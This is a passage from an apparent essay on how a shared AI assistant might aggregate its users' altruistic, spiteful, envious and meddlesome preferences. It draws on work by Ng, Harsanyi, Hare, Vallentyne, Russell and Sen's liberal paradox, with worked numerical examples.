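Some economists doubt that pure concern exists. They argue that if the woman chooses z over x, she must be happier with z. Russell mentions a similar view, that altruism is a form of selfishness that gives the giver a "warm glow". Ng answers with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. Button A sends you to a place of bliss and everyone else to hell. Button B sends you to a place that is 0.1% less blissful, and everyone else to a pleasant country. If you press neither, everyone goes to hell. You will forget everything and never hear from the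 others, so you cannot feel guilty about A or proud of B. Most people would press B, although by construction A makes them happier. Ng concedes that minding is more common, and that much apparent concern may turn out to be minding.

Ng thinks minding has to count because it is part of how people's own lives go. Suppose one of two people must die, and we draw lots. They are the same age and equally capable, but one is single and has no close friends, while the other has many relatives who would grieve for her. Ng thinks most people would hope the second survives. The relatives' suffering is real, and including it does not count anybody's happiness twice. He asks how anyone could disregard a mother's grief at her child's death because her preference is external, when that grief might hurt her more than starvation.

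Suppose that 0.2 of Alice's caring factor of 0.5 in the household reflects changes in her own happiness and the other 0.3 is pure concern. If we ignore Carol's resentment, Ng's rule gives Bob an effective weight of 1.2 instead of 1.5, so he gets 37.5 hours instead of 42.9. That is still more than Alice and Carol, who get 31.3 each. Ng's rule therefore removes the multiple counting but doesn't restore the equality that Dworkin wanted. Dworkin held that nobody should be at a disadvantage because others care less for them than for someone else, as the friendless person in Ng's lottery is.

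Ng and Dworkin disagree about what each person has an equal claim to. Ng gives everyone's happiness the same weight, wherever it comes from. Dworkin wants each person's share of goods and opportunities to be independent of how popular they are. Ng is more convincing about grief, which harms the mother just as a broken leg would. But his rule is hard to apply, because an assistant would have to know how much of Alice's affection affects her happiness. Ng accepts that practical difficulties and bad side effects may justify disregarding many external preferences even when they affect people's happiness.

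### Projects that help one person and cost another

The phrase "double counting" also describes a plain accounting error, which can happen whatever one thinks about Dworkin or Ng. Suppose that the brakes on Alice's bicycle are worn. Replacing them would be worth 8 units of well-being to her, but the money and the lost Saturday would cost her 10. Bob now cares about her with a factor of 0.5. The assistant asks Bob how much he would like Alice to have new brakes, and he says 4, half of what they are worth to her. It adds this up as

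8 + 4 − 10 = 2

and orders the brakes. But Bob would also be sorry about what Alice has to give up, by half of 10. The correct sum is

8 + 4 − 10 − 5 = −3.

Alice is worse off by 2, Bob is unhappy about it by 1, and neither wanted the repair. When all the benefits and costs fall on one person, consistent counting multiplies the net result by 1 plus the caring factors towards that person. As long as nobody is hostile, this makes a good project look better and a bad one look worse, but it can't make a bad project look good or a good one look bad.

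If Bob pays the 10 instead, Alice gains 8, and Bob gains 4 from her good fortune and loses 10. The sum is again 8 + 4 − 10 = 2, but this time it includes every gain and loss. The project passes because Bob's affection gives Alice's well-being an effective weight of 1.5. Without his affection, the total would be −2. Dworkin's objection therefore still applies when everything is counted correctly, because Bob loses out as a result of his fondness for Alice.

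If Bob can give Alice money or hours, though, repairing the brakes is a poor way to help her. Suppose the gift is worth as much to her as to him. He could cancel the repair and give her 9 instead. She would have 9 instead of 8, he would lose 9 instead of 10, and both would be better off, whether or not we count his affection.

This reasoning applies to projects in general. Suppose the amounts a project is worth to each person, for their own sake, add up to less than its cost. We can cancel the project, collect everyone's contribution anyway, and use the money to pay each person what the project was worth to them. Everyone is then as well off as the project would have made them, and there is money left to share out. Anyone who cares about the others, and wants for them what they want for themselves, will prefer this too. If the total is more than the cost, we can charge each person slightly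 less than the project is worth to them, so that everyone gains. In both cases, we only need to know people's private values to work out whether everyone could gain.

The economist Paul Milgrom argued in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993) that cost-benefit analysis should leave out altruistic values. Theodore Bergstrom, whose work on interdependent utilities came up earlier, and Michael Jones-Lee, who studied public spending on safety, derived similar results. These results depend on three conditions: people's concern for others must be non-paternalistic, or *pure*; nobody may be hostile; and it must be possible to compensate people with money or something like it. A shared assistant can often compensate its users by moving hours between them, but it cannot restore a night's sleep that Bob has lost.

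People often care about only part of another person's welfare. Bob may care about Alice's safety on the road but not about her money or free time. Economists call this *paternalistic* altruism. When Alice pays for the brakes, Bob gains 4 with no sympathetic cost to subtract, so the total is 8 − 10 + 4 = 2 after all. A bargain can confirm this. If Bob contributes 3 towards the repair, Alice comes out ahead by 8 − 10 + 3 = 1, and Bob by 4 − 3 = 1. With pure concern, no such bargain exists. Bob would have to contribute 2 just to bring Alice back to where she started, and because she would be no better off than before, he would lose 2 overall.

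Jones-Lee found that a government should count people's willingness to pay for others' safety in full only if safety is all they care about in other people's lives. Most people probably also care about others' costs, but less than about their safety. Suppose new brakes are worth 8 to Alice and cost her 10. If Bob values her benefit at half its size and minds her costs at a fraction q, the total is 8 + 4 − 10 − 10q, which is positive if q is below 0.2. An assistant can't learn q by asking only whether Bob would like Alice to have new brakes.

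It is odd for a rule to give Bob's concern more weight when he considers Alice's wishes less. This does no harm in the bargain, since he pays and she agrees. But his preference becomes meddlesome if the assistant merely adds up the numbers and makes Alice pay for the repair. She then loses 2 because Bob thinks her brakes matter more than she thinks they do.

### Parents, generous users and consent

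The best case for counting altruism seems to be a family. A father who would give up almost anything for his newborn daughter would object if an assistant ignored that. But an assistant that weighs everyone's well-being equally will already give the baby a great deal of help, because she needs it. Ng similarly argues that laws against neglect should ensure that a child's welfare counts as much as the parents', not more. If the father's love adds to the weight the assistant gives his daughter, it will give less help to an orphan with the same needs.

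Users who are kinder than average can lose out too, as generous Bob did when he shared 100 hours with selfish Alice. Russell grants that Bob might resent this, but says that representing his resentment would take a different model, with an extra term for resentment over inequality. Even without resentment, Bob would do better if he could decide for himself how much to give. The table shows how many hours Bob gets if the assistant counts his affection, how many he would keep if the decision were his, and how many he ends up with if the assistant splits the hours evenly and then lets him give some away.

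| Bob's caring factor | Affection counts in the sum | Bob's own choice | Even split, then gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

When Bob's factor is 0.5, he would not give Alice any of his half of an even split, yet he loses ten hours because he likes her. If he knew this, he would have a reason to hide his affection. When his factor is 3 or 10, he gets exactly what he wants in the last column.

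Meacham (2022), in *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent*, offers a principle that supports such gifts. In his example, a parent can work overtime to buy a child a birthday present. This would lower the parent's well-being from 10 to 8 and raise the child's from 10 to 11. The total would drop from 20 to 19, so utilitarianism forbids the overtime. Most people think the parent may work the overtime but doesn't have to.

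If we read these numbers as intrinsic well-being and add a caring factor, the three possible answers differ. The parent wants to work overtime if the factor is above 2, because the child's gain of 1, multiplied by the factor, then outweighs the parent's loss of 2. The sum that counts the parent's affection is higher with overtime when the factor is above 1. At 1.5, an assistant using that sum would sign the parent up for a shift that the parent would rather not work. The sum without affection is always lower with overtime. When the factor is above 2, an assistant using it would reject overtime even though both parent and child prefer it, which violates the Pareto principle.

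Philosophers usually explain such cases by saying that people may disregard their own good, but not other people's. Theodore Sider's version permits an act if it maximises either everyone's total or the total for everyone except the agent. Meacham shows that this permits too little. Suppose the parent could also work two weeks of overtime, which would leave the parent with 7 and the child with 12. Sider's rule lets the parent work either no overtime, which is best overall, or two weeks, which is best for the child. It forbids working one week, even though that is a smaller sacrifice than two.

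Douglas Portmore defended a similar result by arguing that one week is an inefficient sacrifice, because the child gains only half of what the parent loses. With two weeks, the child gains two thirds of what the parent loses. Meacham replies that, by this reasoning, a parent who could pay for college more efficiently by selling a leg would not be allowed to buy a birthday present.

Meacham's alternative lets us ignore a loss up to some amount, and permits any act that is best for at least one such amount. If we ignore none of the parent's loss, staying at home is best. If we ignore up to two units of it, one week of overtime scores 10 + 11 = 21, and no option scores higher. If we ignore the whole loss, two weeks of overtime is best. All three options are therefore permissible.

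He also argues that the sacrifice is acceptable because the parent consents to it, not because the parent is the one acting, as the usual explanation holds. A shared assistant acts on behalf of other people and has no share of the hours to sacrifice, so a rule about disregarding one's own good would not help it decide anything. Under a rule about consent, it can pass on Bob's hours if he agrees and keep them for him if he doesn't.

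Relying on separate gifts has a weakness when several people care about the same person. Suppose Sarah's three friends each care about her as much as themselves, and everyone starts with ten hours. No friend has a reason to give alone, because each values an hour of their own at least as much as an extra hour for Sarah. But if each friend gives her 3⅓ hours, she has 20 and they have 6⅔ each, which all three prefer to the even split. An assistant can propose this joint gift by asking each friend whether they would give if the other two did. The six people who don't care about Sarah keep their ten hours.

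## Spite, envy and pride

An assistant that counts its users' affection for one another may give popular users more than an equal share of help. Counting hostility can be worse, because it gives the assistant a reason to make someone's life go badly. Critics of utilitarianism have long used such cases against it, and their objections apply directly to an unfiltered sum, which adds up users' utilities without removing these preferences.

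### The prejudiced majority and the torturer

The philosopher Bernard Williams, as Chang recounts, imagined a society in which most citizens are so prejudiced against a small minority that merely knowing about its presence is very unpleasant for them. Williams observed that a utilitarian calculation might well favour removing the minority, especially if the group was small and the prejudice severe. He asked whether the unpleasant experiences of prejudiced people should count at all.

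Amartya Sen's objection compares two ways of helping one person at another's expense. Suppose a rich person has a utility of 10 and a poor person 4. In one outcome, the government gives some of the rich person's wealth to the poor person, so the rich person's utility falls to 8 and the poor person's rises to 7. In the other, the government leaves the wealth where it is but lets the poor person, who is a sadist, torture the rich one, and their utilities change by the same amounts.

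Sen was criticising *welfarism*, the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on people's utilities. A welfarist has to rank the two outcomes equally. Changing the weights doesn't help, nor does replacing the sum with a rule that favours the worst off, because the utilities are the same in both outcomes. To prefer redistribution to torture, an assistant needs information about where the utility comes from. Sen called this "non-utility information", though the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that the reasons why people want things are still information about their utility.

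### Hare's reply

In an essay in the volume edited by Sen and Williams, the utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare accepted the logic of these examples. He conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it was intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense. He was also confident that letting a sadist torture someone would almost never maximise utility, because the victim's suffering normally exceeds the sadist's pleasure, sadists can often find substitute pleasures or even recover, and allowing torture has enormous side effects.

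Hare also explained why the examples seem so damning. Ordinary people need moral principles simple enough to teach and firm enough to survive stress and self-deception. Someone with unlimited time and knowledge, whom Hare compares to an archangel, could work out the right answer in each case. But even the archangel would bring up children on simple principles, choosing those that work best in the situations the children are likely to meet. On this view, our horror at satisfying the Nazi comes from good principles that weren't designed for such a strange case, so it doesn't refute utilitarianism.

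Chang replies that the desire doesn't need to be fantastically intense if enough people share it. Suppose expelling one person lowers that person's utility by 1,000 units and raises each bigot's by a hundredth of a unit. If there are more than 100,000 bigots, the expulsion raises the total. Harsanyi made the same point in a 1988 paper. Giving hostile preferences less weight doesn't solve the problem. At a tenth of their normal weight, the threshold rises to a million bigots.

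Hare suggested elsewhere that in actual cases it is better to discourage harmful pleasures, in the hope that people will give them up. Chang objects that this makes the wrongness of genocide depend on whether prejudices can change. We would still oppose genocide if we learned that prejudices could not change.

Prejudice can also matter in much less extreme cases. Chang asks whether racism should count in favour of segregation, or xenophobia in favour of trade barriers. If the other costs and benefits are nearly equal, even weak prejudices could determine the policy. Carol's resentment has a similar effect in the household. Her caring factor of −0.8 towards Bob fits Hare's claim about sadists, since Bob loses more than she gains from his loss. But if the assistant counts her resentment as well as Alice's affection, Bob gets 25.9 hours of help instead of 42.9.

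Hare's two levels of thinking may still give a designer a reason to exclude spite. An assistant that maximises the sum reasons like the archangel but with far less information, so it has to estimate how much Carol enjoys Bob's misfortunes and how much they hurt him. Hare thought that agents who may get such calculations wrong do better with firm principles. If he was right, a simple rule against acting on spite might produce more well-being than estimating the value of spite each time.

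### Harsanyi's argument from goodwill

Harsanyi wanted malice excluded regardless of how the numbers turn out. He held that all our moral commitments to other people come from general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards Carol cannot oblige anybody to help her hurt Bob. A wish that goodwill cannot support therefore has no place in the sum. Harsanyi added that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality."

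This argument moves from "I have no obligation to help Carol hurt Bob" to the stronger claim that "Carol's malice should have no weight". The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites as holding the opposite view, thought that no pleasure is bad in itself. According to Smart, sadists repel us because, in our world, they invariably do harm. He could agree that we should not help Carol hurt Bob, but on the grounds that Bob would lose more than she would gain.

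The two views can be separated by a case in which spite has no victim. Suppose Carol is delighted because she wrongly believes that Bob has missed his train. Smart would count her delight as good. Harsanyi's argument doesn't show that Smart is wrong, because helping Carol stay cheerful would hurt nobody. The argument supports the narrower principle that Carol's malice cannot justify any part of a loss to Bob. This is enough to exclude her resentment when an assistant divides a fixed number of hours, since she can be satisfied only by making Bob worse off.

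Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy is compatible with the exclusion but gives no reason for it. In a 1977 book, he distinguished a *corrected* utility function, which leaves out preferences based on factual mistakes, from a *censored* one, which leaves out antisocial preferences. He thought a correction was justified if the person would approve of it once they knew about the mistakes. He thought censorship was justified because an ideal observer would have no moral sympathy with antisocial preferences. Carol has no reason to approve of the censorship, though she might welcome a correction.

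It is also hard to see why the argument should exclude only sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Greed can stay in the sum, because a greedy person doesn't aim at anybody's loss, but favouritism can hurt Bob just as much as hostility. Suppose Alice no longer has any feelings about Bob, so that only Carol's feelings affect the weights. If Carol loves Alice with a caring factor of 1 and is indifferent to Bob, he gets 25 hours. He also gets 25 hours if Carol is indifferent to Alice and resents him with a factor of −1/3. Goodwill towards Carol seems no better a reason for taking hours from Bob in the first case than in the second.

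The exclusion also misses people who are hostile on principle. Some of Williams's majority may bear the minority no malice but sincerely believe its way of life is wrong. Williams suggested that a utilitarian could ignore discomfort that comes only from views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. Leaving out all external preferences, as Harsanyi came to recommend in his 1988 paper on malevolent preferences, deals with both favouritism and principled hostility.

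Harsanyi had been looking for a more general test. In a note to the 1977 essay, he mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we are morally obliged to respect only people's *legitimate* interests. Harsanyi complained that Nelson gave no clear criterion of legitimacy, but thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarianism.

### Unauthorised welfare

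In *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, Peter Vallentyne (1991) looks for a position between ignoring hostile preferences and taking them at face value. He calls welfare *unauthorised* when it comes from suspect attitudes, such as malice, envy or racism, and leaves it to each moral theory to specify which attitudes are suspect. A person's *full* utility includes all of their welfare, while their *reconstructed* utility leaves out or repairs the unauthorised part.

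In one of his examples, Robert chooses music for himself and Maria. He likes disco and opera equally, Maria likes only disco, and neither likes jazz. Robert is somewhat malicious and enjoys it when Maria has to listen to music she dislikes. Maria is meddlesome and wants Robert to hear opera or, preferably, jazz.

| Music | Total reconstructed utility | Robert's full utility | Maria's full utility | Total full utility |
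|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Opera | 60 | 120 | 70 | 190 |
| Jazz | 0 | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Vallentyne first finds the option with the highest reconstructed total, which is disco. He then looks at the full utilities and rules out any option that leaves someone worse off than disco would. This excludes jazz, because Robert would have 50 instead of 60. Of the remaining options, opera has the highest full total, so Robert should play opera. (If several options tie for the highest reconstructed total, Vallentyne rules out an option only if it makes someone worse off than all of them would.)

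Maximizing the sum of reconstructed utilities would select disco, even though both people prefer opera to disco. If full utilities were summed instead, the result would be jazz, which would leave Robert worse off. Vallentyne's procedure counts suspect preferences only when doing so makes nobody worse off. If Maria didn't care what Robert listened to, opera would give her 0 instead of 60, and the procedure would select disco no matter how much Robert enjoyed her discomfort.

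This also protects Williams's minority, however many people want it gone. Vallentyne admits that such strong protection may seem implausible when many people would each gain a lot and one person would lose only slightly. He replies that the rule looks better once we picture the malice or racism behind those gains. Besides, if so many people gain so much, they can almost always compensate the person who loses.

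In the household, the procedure has the same effect as ignoring Carol's resentment. If only her resentment is suspect, the best division by reconstructed utilities gives Bob 42.9 hours and the others 28.6 each. Any other division would leave at least one of the three worse off in full utility. Carol would do better if she resented only Bob's having the best bedroom, because she could then offer him enough hours to make him happy to move.

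Vallentyne acknowledges that the procedure is inconsistent in one sense, because removing an option it doesn't choose can change what it does choose. Suppose that Robert, Maria and Sue care only about how far ahead they are of whoever has the least money, and that their reconstructed utility is the money they get.

| Division | Money for Robert, Maria, Sue | Full utilities | Total full utility |
|---|---|---|---|
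| x | $60, $60, $60 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| y | $60, $40, $30 | 30, 10, 0 | 40 |
| z | $40, $40, $70 | 0, 0, 30 | 30 |

When all three divisions are available, x is best by reconstructed utility. Nobody has less full utility under y than under x, so the procedure chooses y, which has the highest full total. But if x is unavailable, z is best by reconstructed utility, because more money is distributed under it than under y. Sue would lose her lead of $30 if the procedure chose y, so it now chooses z. Vallentyne defends this by arguing that the sacrifice we can ask of someone plausibly depends on the alternatives.

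The first choice is more troubling than the inconsistency. The procedure rejects an equal split in favour of one that hands out $50 less and halves Sue's share, just so that Robert and Maria can feel superior. Sue doesn't object, but only because the example assumes she doesn't care about money for its own sake.

### Envy and pride in the sum

Russell thinks people's hostile preferences come less from sadism and malice than from envy and pride. In his terms, Alice is envious if she is unhappy that Bob is better off than her, and proud if she is happy to be better off than Bob. The development economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

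To include envy and pride in his model, Russell makes Alice's utility depend on the difference between her well-being and Bob's. If C is her caring factor towards him, E the strength of her envy and P the strength of her pride, then

U_A = w_A + C w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B).

Collecting the terms gives

U_A = (1 + E + P) w_A + (C − E − P) w_B.

Envy and pride therefore reduce the coefficient on Bob's well-being just as malice would. If Alice cares about Bob with a factor of 0.5 but has an envy of 0.4 and a pride of 0.3, the coefficient is −0.2, so she would rather he were worse off even though she cares about him.

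Unlike malice, envy and pride also increase the coefficient on a person's own well-being. Suppose Carol has no malice towards Bob but envies him with a strength of 0.8. Her utility is then 1.8 times her own well-being minus 0.8 times his. When everyone's utilities are added with equal weights, including Alice's affection for Bob, the effective weights are 1 for Alice, 0.7 for Bob and 1.8 for Carol. Carol gets 51.4 hours, up from 37 when she was merely resentful, while Alice gets 28.6 and Bob gets 20.

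The apparent reward for envy here again depends on the choice of scale. Dividing Carol's utility by 1.8 doesn't change her choices, but it returns the coefficient on her own well-being to 1 and makes the coefficient on Bob's −0.44. Carol and Alice then get 32.7 hours each and Bob gets 34.5.

Envy can also cancel out. If Bob envies Carol as much as she envies him, their two envy terms add up to

−0.8(w_B − w_C) − 0.8(w_C − w_B) = 0.

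In Russell's model, an assistant that gives equal weights to two people who envy each other equally would behave as if neither was envious. The same is true of equal pride. Mutual malice, however, lowers both people's effective weights. This fits Russell's account of *positional goods*, which people value partly because others have less of them, such as an Olympic medal or a prestigious education. He takes the term from the economist Fred Hirsch. Competition for these goods is like a zero-sum game, because one person can move up only if another moves down.

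Russell calls the formula somewhat oversimplified. One simplification is that it lets Alice's envy make her happier the further ahead she gets. Ordinary envy would stop once she had caught up with Bob, and pride would begin there. Suppose two equally weighted people share an assistant and both have the same E and P, but each feels envy only when behind and pride only when ahead. The sum is then

w_A + w_B + (P − E) × the gap between them.

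If envy is stronger than pride, the assistant has an extra reason to keep the two people equal, but if pride is stronger, it has a reason to create inequality. With 100 hours to divide and P − E = 0.2, it would give one person 60 hours and the other 40, and either person could get the larger share. Counting pride would make one person worse off just so that the other could enjoy being ahead.

People usually compare what they can see, such as possessions and status, rather than well-being. Alice may envy Bob's new car without noticing how miserable he made himself to pay for it. If an assistant relieved her envy by helping Bob less, it could widen a gap in well-being that already favoured her.

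Russell supports a "cautious" bias against sadism and malice, but he is more hesitant about giving envy and pride little or no weight. It is hard to tell someone who cares a lot about others but is envious from someone who cares only a little. He also worries about the consequences of ignoring such widespread motives. Some psychologists hold that people's self-esteem depends on their standing in groups and on how their groups compare with others, so ignoring pride might damage self-respect and admiration for others.

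These are good reasons not to ignore everything that goes with pride. If Bob is miserable because he thinks he is a failure, his misery lowers his own well-being, and an assistant can try to relieve it without harming anybody. These reasons are weaker when it comes to counting a wish that somebody else have less. Russell hopes that people who deal with purely altruistic machines every day may become less proud and envious.

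### How common spite is, and what looks like it

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, estimated how people value each other's payoffs from games that 73 undergraduates played in groups of four to eight. In each game, one student chose between two options, each of which gave the chooser and another student payoffs of 1 to 5. The other student could not retaliate or negotiate within the game. Students also took turns predicting what others would choose.

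Stanley and colleagues compared 476 possible utility functions. The one that worked best had seven parameters, including separate ones for self-interest, altruism, envy when behind and guilt when ahead. On average, students valued their own payoffs about three times as much as other people's. But about 27% had a negative altruism parameter, meaning they preferred others to get less, other things being equal. On another measure, of how much people wanted to come out ahead, about 27% had competitive preferences.

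These figures do not show that a quarter of people are sadists. Twenty-seven per cent of 73 is only about 20 students. The students were unpaid, so they may have had little to lose by being nasty. About 16% of them also had a negative self-interest parameter, which would mean they wanted less for themselves. That seems unlikely, so some of the negative estimates may reflect careless or playful choices. The games also measured attitudes to fellow players, whereas a shared assistant may have to deal with long-standing grudges against a particular person.

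Experimenters can make spite more costly by charging people for it. In the *money-burning game*, which Zizzo and Oswald studied in 2001, participants decide whether to spend some of their own money to destroy somebody else's. Neither a purely selfish person nor a kind one would pay to do this, but people who do are not necessarily spiteful.

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) shows how a wish to punish people who deserve it can produce the same behaviour. In the first phase, participants earned £1 plus up to £1 more for solving tasks. Participants in the second phase received £2.25 and another £0.40 that they could use to reduce the first group's bonuses. They knew that nobody would gain money from this. They made a decision for each of 13 cases, and the experimenters carried out one of these decisions, chosen at random. The experimenters designed the game so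 that the main motive for reducing someone's bonus would be that the person had not deserved it, having looked up answers with a language model.

Someone with this motive wants cheats to lose money, but may have nothing against people who earned theirs honestly. If Carol wants Bob to lose some hours because he broke her bicycle, an assistant can ask whether she would still want this if he were innocent. Russell counts revenge as malice but accepts that it helps to keep a community in line. He argues that a policy based on deterrence and prevention could be equally effective, weighing the harm to the wrongdoer against the benefits to everyone else. The assistant could then take hours from Bob if this would protect other people's bicycles, without counting Carol's satisfaction.

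A grievance about unfair shares can look like spite too. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who rejects an offer of $2 out of $10 loses $2, but the proposer loses $8, and they end up equal. Researchers have often taken such rejections as a sign that people dislike unfairness, but *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game (2018)* cites evidence that some people who reject low offers simply want to be better off than the other player.

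To tell these people apart, we can look at what they do when they are ahead. In a *dictator game*, one player decides alone how to divide the money, so someone who dislikes inequality should share it, while someone who wants to be better off should keep it. But people may also share because they think it is right, so sharing doesn't show for certain that they dislike inequality.

In the household, what would satisfy Carol shows whether she has a grievance or is spiteful. If she thinks Bob gets more than his fair share of help, the assistant could satisfy her by giving her more without reducing his. If she is spiteful, she will still want him to have less after their shares are equal. Her complaint about fairness may also be correct, which would give the assistant a reason to act on it regardless of how angry she is.

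Wanting to win a game is different again. If Carol plays chess against Bob, she wants him to lose only because she can't win otherwise. She doesn't have to want him to lose to anyone else, and he might be disappointed if she didn't try. In the experiment by Stanley and colleagues, competitiveness was unrelated to sadism, so a person could want to come out ahead and still prefer others to do well. Harsanyi's argument from goodwill allows an assistant to help such a person. Someone who wishes both players well can teach Carol a better opening, but has no reason to keep Bob awake the night before the match.

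## Meddlesome preferences and Sen's liberal paradox

Carol's resentment and Alice's affection are both about how well Bob's life goes. A meddlesome preference, such as Alice's wish that he work on job applications instead of his model railway, is about what he does. If Alice's preference is meddlesome, she will still want Bob to apply for jobs after learning that the railway makes him happier than any job would, whereas she would change her mind if she cared only about his well-being.

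Wanting to change what someone else does isn't always meddling. If Bob plays the drums at two in the morning, Alice may want him to stop because she can't sleep, which is a preference about her own life. If he reads quietly until two and she wants him to stop because she thinks adults should be in bed by eleven, she is meddling. John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction. According to *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019), he held that merely disliking an action does not make it damaging to one's interests. Mill would have let people do things that everyone else disapproved of, as long as disapproval was the only objection.

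This distinction is lost in an unfiltered sum. Suppose staying up until two is worth 3 units of utility to Bob, while Alice and Carol would each gain 2 if he went to bed at eleven, and all the weights are 1. The assistant, which controls the lights, turns off Bob's lamp at eleven because 4 is more than 3. It does this even if nobody cares how well his life goes, for good or ill, so that his effective weight is still 1. His well-being counts as much as anyone else's, but he no longer decides when to go to bed. In a building where 40 other residents use the same assistant, a gain of 0.1 each would be enough to outweigh Bob's 3.

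### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, asked whether any method of making group decisions could reliably protect choices like Bob's. His examples included whether to have pink or white walls, and whether to sleep on one's back or belly. He thought society should let people decide such things for themselves, even if most of their neighbours disagreed. But he proved that no method can always meet the following three conditions.

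1. The method picks at least one option, whatever consistent preferences people have. Economists call this condition *unrestricted domain*.
2. The method obeys the Pareto principle, so it never picks an option if everyone prefers another one that is available.
3. At least two people each have a *protected domain*, containing at least one pair of options that differ only in something private to that person. If the person prefers one option in the pair, the method doesn't pick the other while the preferred one is available. Sen called this condition *minimal liberalism*.

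Minimal liberalism requires only that two people have one private choice each, while most liberals would want everybody to have many.

Sen's proof uses a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a lewd person. There are three options:

- a: the prude reads the book.
- b: the lewd person reads it.
- c: nobody reads it.

The prude ranks the options c, a, b. He would like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd person have it. The lewd person ranks them a, b, c. He would enjoy the book, but would be even happier if the prude had to read it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's explanation that the lewd person wants to corrupt the prude even more than he wants to enjoy his own corruption, and that the prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands.

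We can now rule out every option. Options a and c differ only in whether the prude reads the book, and he prefers not to, so a is out. Options b and c differ only in whether the lewd person reads it, and he wants to, so c is out. That leaves b, but both people prefer a to b, so the Pareto principle rules it out too.

In this example, the two private choices have an option in common, namely c. The theorem also holds if they have none in common. Suppose Alice decides between p and q, and Bob between r and s. Alice ranks the four options s, p, q, r, and Bob ranks them q, r, s, p. Alice's choice rules out q and Bob's rules out s. Both prefer s to p and q to r, so the Pareto principle rules out p and r. (If both people had the same pair, they would contradict each other whenever they disagreed.)

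Defining liberty differently doesn't seem to help much. Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, cite Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, who concluded that the problem persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights they could think of. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a *republican* account of freedom, which says roughly that people are free if nobody has arbitrary power over them. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this account, once formalised, closely resembles minimal liberalism and faces a version of the same paradox.

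### Adding up the utilities

Suppose the prude's utilities for a, b and c are 6, 0 and 10, and the lewd person's are 10, 8 and 0. Compared with c, the prude would lose 4 by reading the book and 10 if the lewd person read it. The lewd person would gain 8 by reading it and 10 if the prude did. The last three columns of the table include only each person's gain or loss from reading the book himself, with c set to zero.

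| Option | Prude's utility | Lewd person's utility | Unfiltered sum | Prude, own reading only | Lewd person, own reading only | Filtered sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: prude reads | 6 | 10 | 16 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| b: lewd person reads | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| c: nobody reads | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that maximises the unfiltered sum of preferences makes the prude read a book he would rather not read. An assistant that counts only preferences about what each person reads themselves gives the book to the lewd person, although both people would rather the prude read it.

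But if we count only what each person wants for himself, both are better off under b than under a. The prude avoids a book he dislikes, and the lewd person gets one he enjoys. Both prefer a to b only because each cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself.

Saari and Petron credit Fine (1975) with noticing that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Left alone, the prude won't read and the lewd person will, which gives b, though both would prefer a. In the usual story, cooperating gets both prisoners shorter sentences, but here it would give each person a worse evening in exchange for control over the other's.

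Different weights don't rescue the lewd person's choice. If the prude has a weight of 1 and the lewd person a weight of k, the totals are

a: 6 + 10k

b: 8k

c: 10.

With any positive weights, option a beats b, so the assistant never chooses b, the only option that respects both private choices. If k is above 0.4, a also beats c, and the assistant makes the prude read. If k is below 0.4, the assistant chooses c, so nobody reads and it keeps the book from someone who wants it.

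A sum of utilities with positive weights always satisfies the Pareto principle, because if every user prefers x to y, each term a_i U_i is larger for x, and so is the total. By Sen's theorem, such a sum therefore can't guarantee two people their private choices for all possible preferences. A rule that favours the worst off has the same problem, because it also satisfies the Pareto principle. Harsanyi's premises include that principle, so an assistant that satisfies them for users' preferences as they stand cannot promise those users control over their private lives.

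A weighted sum can't guarantee even one person control over a private choice. We could triple Bob's weight to let him read until two, but somebody who felt strongly enough about bedtimes could still override him. Limiting how strong anyone's preferences can be wouldn't solve this, because on some nights Bob may only slightly prefer to stay up, and the decision is still supposed to be his.

### How strong the meddling has to be

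Julian Blau (1975), in *Liberal Values and Independence*, defined a meddlesome person as someone who opposes another person's private choice more strongly than they care about their own. He compared strengths using only rankings, so one preference is stronger than another if the gap between its two options is wider and contains the other preference's gap. The prude ranks the options c, a, b, so the gap between c and b contains the one between c and a. He therefore cares more about stopping the lewd person than about avoiding the book. The lewd person ranks them a, b, c, so he cares more about making the prude read than about reading. The utilities above give the same result, with 10 against 4 for the prude and 10 against 8 for the lewd person.

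Blau showed that when two people each have a private choice, the conflict can arise only if both are meddlesome, as the example with four options illustrates. Alice privately prefers p to q, and Bob privately prefers r to s. The Pareto principle completes the cycle only if both people prefer s to p and q to r, so Alice must rank the options s, p, q, r. Her opposition to Bob's choice of r over s spans her whole ranking, while her own private preference spans only the middle. The same reasoning applies to Bob.

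One tolerant person is therefore enough to prevent the conflict. Suppose the prude still prefers that nobody read the book, but would now rather the lewd person read it than read it himself, so he ranks the options c, b, a. The two no longer agree that a is better than b, so b satisfies the Pareto principle and respects both private choices.

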